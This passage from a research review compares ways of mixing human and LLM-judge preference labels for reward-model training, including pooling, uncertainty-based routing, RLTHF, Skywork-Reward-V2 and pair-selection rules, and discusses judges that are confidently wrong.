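Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 L label comparisons of Reddit summaries, then trained a reward model on both those labels and OpenAI's human labels. The language model trained with this reward model beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained with human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two models directly had no clear preference. After a correction for length, the win rates were 61% and 67%. OpenAI's dataset already had human labels for 92,000 comparisons,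 so the AI labels may have added little. Lee and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, using far more AI labels than human ones, or training on AI labels first and then asking people to compare the improved model's answers.

Pooling works particularly badly when the two sources disagree. Suppose 80% of people prefer the short answer to a certain kind of question, but the judge picks it only 30% of the time. A reward model trained on equal numbers of human and judge labels will learn to predict 55%, which matches neither people nor the judge.

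Splitting a budget between the two sources can make the imbalance much worse. In Banerjee and colleagues' study, a human conversation pair cost about 130 times as much as a synthetic one. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the budget goes to human data, then

$$\frac{n_{\text{synthetic}}}{n_{\text{human}}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha} \times 130$$

where each $n$ is a number of pairs. With 90% of the money going to human data, the ratio is $(0.1/0.9) \times 130 = 14.4$. Human data gets nine times the money, but each pair costs 130 times as much. In the example above, the reward model would now learn to predict 33%, close to the judge's 30%. The next table shows what $13,000 buys at the study's prices.

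| Share spent on human data | Human pairs | Synthetic pairs | Synthetic pairs per human pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9,000 | 127,000 | 14 |
| 95% | 9,500 | 64,000 | 6.7 |
| 99% | 9,900 | 13,000 | 1.3 |

The researchers trained models only on splits from 95/5 to 99/1, where synthetic pairs dominate least. For nearly every model and task, the mixture did worse than the better of the two sources alone, and sometimes worse than both. Llama's summaries won between 52% and 56% of comparisons at every split, compared with 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. Qwen came closest to an exception on conversation, where the better of two runs slightly beat the best result with human data alone at two splits, but the average didn't.

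The relative numbers of human and synthetic pairs can't fully explain these results. Synthetic summaries cost more than synthetic conversations, so the 99/1 split for summaries contained about 9,900 human pairs and only 6,700 synthetic ones. Llama still did worse than with 10,000 human pairs alone. Models trained on the mixture also wrote oddly short summaries, averaging 37 tokens, compared with 92 after synthetic data and 213 after human data. These runs mixed prompts and responses as well as labels, and the models first imitated the chosen responses from both sources. The two sources may therefore have clashed more in writing style than in preferences.

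### Using uncertainty to choose pairs for people

A developer can instead ask people to label only the pairs where the judge is likely to be wrong. Soft labels make these pairs easier to find because they record the judge's confidence, which hard labels leave out. If a judge is well calibrated, a randomly chosen person will reject its choice on 45 of every 100 pairs labelled 0.55, but on only five of every 100 labelled 0.95. At $0.67 per human label, each disagreement costs about $1.49 to find in the first group and $13.40 in the second.

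*AURA* (2026) applies this idea. It estimates the probability that a person would agree with each of the judge's choices, and uses these estimates to correct labels under a limited budget for human review. The same approach can work without people. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025), a reward model handles the cases where its uncertainty is low, and a stronger, more expensive judge handles the rest.

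A label near 0.5 can also reflect real disagreement among people, though, in which case asking one of them only adds a random vote.

### Learning which pairs to send to people

A developer can learn by experiment which kinds of pairs benefit from a human label, instead of relying on the judge's confidence. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes how researchers at Ai2, a research institute, did this with MultiPref, which has both human and GPT-4 labels for each pair. They built many trial datasets, each with human labels for a different selection of pairs and GPT-4 labels for the rest. They then trained a reward model on each dataset and recorded the model's score on RewardBench.

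They then fitted a quadratic regression to predict that score from counts of the kinds of pairs that had human labels, such as pairs with long prompts or two very similar responses. The squared terms allow for diminishing returns, so the hundredth human label on long prompts can add less than the first. With the regression, they could score a new split between people and GPT-4 instantly, without training a reward model. The researchers simulated many splits and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

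A reward model trained on MultiPref scored higher on RewardBench when about 37% of the labels came from humans than when all of them did, and Miranda reports similar results on other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex, probably because GPT-4 can handle the simple cases and the hardest ones are at least as difficult for people as for GPT-4.

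The test favors the method because the regression was trained to predict RewardBench scores, so a mixture could score higher partly because it suits that benchmark. The method also needs both human and automated labels for its trial datasets, so a developer saves money only by reusing the regression on new pairs.

### Correcting the judge's likely mistakes

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for labels that don't fit the automated judge's general pattern. GPT-4o first labels every pair, and the researchers train a reward model on those labels. For each pair, they subtract the reward model's score for the response GPT-4o rejected from its score for the one GPT-4o chose. A large positive gap means the label fits GPT-4o's general pattern and is probably right. A negative gap means the reward model scored the rejected response higher, even though it was trained on GPT-4o's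 labels, so the label is suspect.

Sorting the pairs by this gap gives a curve with two sharp bends, which mark roughly where labels become more or less reliable. If the upper bend is at a gap of +3, for example, labels above +3 are likely to be right. The method reverses labels below −3 without human review, because the reward model's scores strongly contradict them. People then label the other suspect pairs, starting from a gap of −3.

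The researchers then train a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on GPT-4o's more reliable labels. They leave out the suspect labels and, at first, many of the borderline ones. They then calculate new gaps and start another round. Each round collects human labels for 4% of a random quarter of the dataset, so six rounds cover 6% of the whole. The final reward model labels all the pairs.

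Human labels for 6% of Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs raised accuracy on test pairs from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6%. For Reddit summaries, human labels for 7% of pairs raised it from 78.8% to 88.0%. The researchers then used DPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set of labels. The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet preferred the trained model's response to the response from the same model before DPO.

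| Labels | Anthropic pairs | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% human labels chosen at random | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

These results probably overstate what the method would achieve with real raters. The "human" labels came from existing datasets, and the researchers cleaned them first. They trained a reward model on all the original labels and reversed every label that conflicted with the model's scores (25% for the Anthropic pairs and 20% for the summaries). The cleaned labels therefore matched those scores on every pair. Real raters contradict one another much more often, so a small sample of their labels would be a less reliable guide to the rest. The cleaning also required a human label for every pair, which is the expense the method is meant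 to avoid. Xu and colleagues argue that errors in the old labels would have penalised their method unfairly, and that raters with fewer pairs to label would make fewer mistakes.

In a further test, targeted human labels had almost no effect when they were simply added to a much larger set of automated ones. Starting from the weaker GPT-4o mini, five rounds of the full method raised accuracy on the Anthropic pairs from 75.0% to 87.7%. The full method also repeats the human labels and leaves out the borderline GPT-4o mini labels. Without those two steps, accuracy reached only 75.8%, about the same as the 75.7% reached without human labels.

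### Using human labels to guide the judge

Human labels can also show a judge how to label other pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* gathered 40 million existing pairs from public datasets. In the first stage, language models described each pair they processed, including the task type and the qualities a user would want. People checked the labels and descriptions of a small set of pairs. The paper then trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the human-checked set.

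For each human-checked pair, the system retrieved $k$ similar pairs from the unchecked pool:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

Here $p$ is the probability the reward model gave to the response that people chose, and the brackets mean rounding up. If $p$ is 0.4, the reward model is wrong and the system retrieves eight similar pairs. The system retrieves three if $p$ is 0.7 and one if $p$ is 0.95. Labelling therefore concentrates on pairs similar to those the reward model predicts poorly. Several language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in their prompts. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

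The second stage used no new human labels. The team trained another reward model on only the human-checked pairs and used it to help decide which of the remaining pairs to keep. People had checked fewer than 500,000 of the 26 million pairs in the final dataset, or under 2%.

In a single-round test, filtering by language models alone raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models human-labelled examples added 0.9 points to their gain. After eight rounds, data filtered with human guidance led to a score of 79.0, compared with 74.2 without that guidance. The team's 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8.

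Much of the benefit came from the tools that raters used. When raters saw only the conversation and the two responses, their work raised the score by 0.4 points, which could be chance. Adding the descriptions written by language models raised the gain to 1.1 points, and also letting raters use web search and chatbots raised it to 3.2. The most useful "human" labels therefore already combined human and automated judgement. Raters also prioritized questions with objective answers and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. The method may work less well on matters of taste, where a chatbot can't look up the answer.

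### Choosing which responses to compare

A developer can also choose which responses to compare before anyone labels them. Melikidze and colleagues tested several rules for this with a language model as the only judge, but a developer could use the same rules to choose pairs for people to label.

The system predicts a plausible range of scores for each answer. One of its rules, DeltaUCB, picks the two answers with the largest possible gap between their scores, measured from the top of one range to the bottom of the other. Suppose answer A could score from 1.5 to 2.5, B from 0 to 3 and C from −1.5 to −0.5. DeltaUCB picks B and C, because their scores could be 4.5 apart. A related rule, DRTS, draws random scores from the plausible ranges and pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one.

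A rule called InfoMax instead picks the most uncertain comparison. In this example that is A and B, because the probability that A is better could be anywhere from 18% to 92%. The next table shows how much DPO on each selection of pairs raised a model's average score on four tests, and how much the same pairs raised a reward model's score on RewardBench 2. Both are in percentage points.

| Rule for choosing pairs | DPO model | Reward model |
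|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

For DPO, picking the most uncertain comparisons was worse than picking at random, so sending uncertain pairs to human raters may not help. Those pairs often contain two similar answers, and DPO training may gain little from them even if the label is right. Uncertain pairs worked better for training reward models, though InfoMax's lead over random selection was small enough to be due to chance. Human review of uncertain pairs may therefore be more useful for training a reward model, which can then label clearer pairs for DPO.

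### When the judge is confidently wrong

Any rule based on uncertainty fails when a judge gives a wrong label with high confidence. Suppose a judge always favours longer answers and gives the 356-word necklace answer a 0.95 probability of being better. Even if most people prefer the short answer, the pair goes into training without review.

The method in *RLTHF* has the same weakness. Its reward model would also learn to score longer responses higher, so the gap between the two scores for this pair would be large and the label would look especially safe. Xu and colleagues do have people check some of the safest-looking labels, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset, or about 160 of Anthropic's 161,000 pairs. Checking that many would expose a judge that was usually wrong. But if a bias spoiled 3% of the labels, the sample would contain about five examples, which would be hard to tell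 from ordinary disagreement.

Several automated judges can agree on a wrong label, so sending people only the pairs on which the judges disagree can miss mistakes. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction, four people checked 50 pairs on which three judges had agreed and 50 on which they had split two to one. People reached a consensus on 31 of the unanimous pairs and 19 of the split ones. The judges' label contradicted that consensus on seven of the 31 and eight of the 19. In this small sample, sending only the split pairs to people would have caught eight mistakes and missed seven.

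One protection is to give every pair some chance of human review, however sure the judge is. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses random selection of this kind to compare finished models, with probabilities that can depend on a judge's estimates. A developer who knows those probabilities can correct the judge's labels on average. If the judge's label is $q$, a person's choice is $z$ (1 or 0) and the chance of review is $\pi$, the corrected label for a reviewed pair is

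$$q + \frac{z-q}{\pi}$$

and unreviewed pairs keep the label $q$. Suppose a judge gives A 0.95 on ten pairs where everyone prefers B, and a person reviews one of them. Nine labels stay at 0.95 and the tenth becomes $0.95 - 0.95/0.1 = -8.55$, so the average is zero, as it should be. The correction works on average no matter how biased the judge is, but a label of −8.55 is far too noisy to be useful alone. It is better suited to measuring a judge's bias over many pairs.

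Once a developer has measured a consistent bias, a few human labels can help correct it. *DIAL* (2026) adjusts the consensus of a panel of judges using a small number of human comparisons. Staying close to the consensus works well when judge labels are plentiful, but when they are scarce, it is better to let the human comparisons change it. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) sets separate budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Its selection method beat a rival in all 15 combinations of budgets. However, it also relied on 8,575 earlier comparisons that had both human and judge labels, so it used many more human labels than the budgets count.

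### Do the positive and negative results conflict?

The two sets of results mostly answer different questions. Lee et al. and Banerjee et al. tested whether adding automated data would improve on plenty of human data. *RLTHF* and *Skywork-Reward-V2* started with automated labels and tested how few human labels were needed to fix them.

The proportion of human labels doesn't explain the difference either. In a 90/10 split of the money, human pairs make up 6.5% of the data, more than the 2% in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. But the developers used the labels differently. In the pooled datasets, each human label was one more example among thousands. In the targeted methods, developers also used human labels to decide which automated labels to keep and to guide the labelling of other pairs. Afzali and colleagues used human labels in a similar way when they trained a small annotator on 30% of a dataset's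 human labels.

It is less clear how much of the benefit comes from choosing the right pairs. In the *RLTHF* experiment, random human labels raised the win rate by 3.3 points on the Anthropic pairs and 0.6 on summaries, while the targeted method raised it by 8.9 and 3.1. But the random version didn't repeat the human labels or have a reward model relabel the dataset, so the choice of pairs wasn't the only difference. A fair test would use the same training procedure and the same number of labels from real raters for both versions, then have people compare the finished models. Banerjee and colleagues propose testing whether a small amount of targeted human data can raise the ceiling they found with synthetic data.
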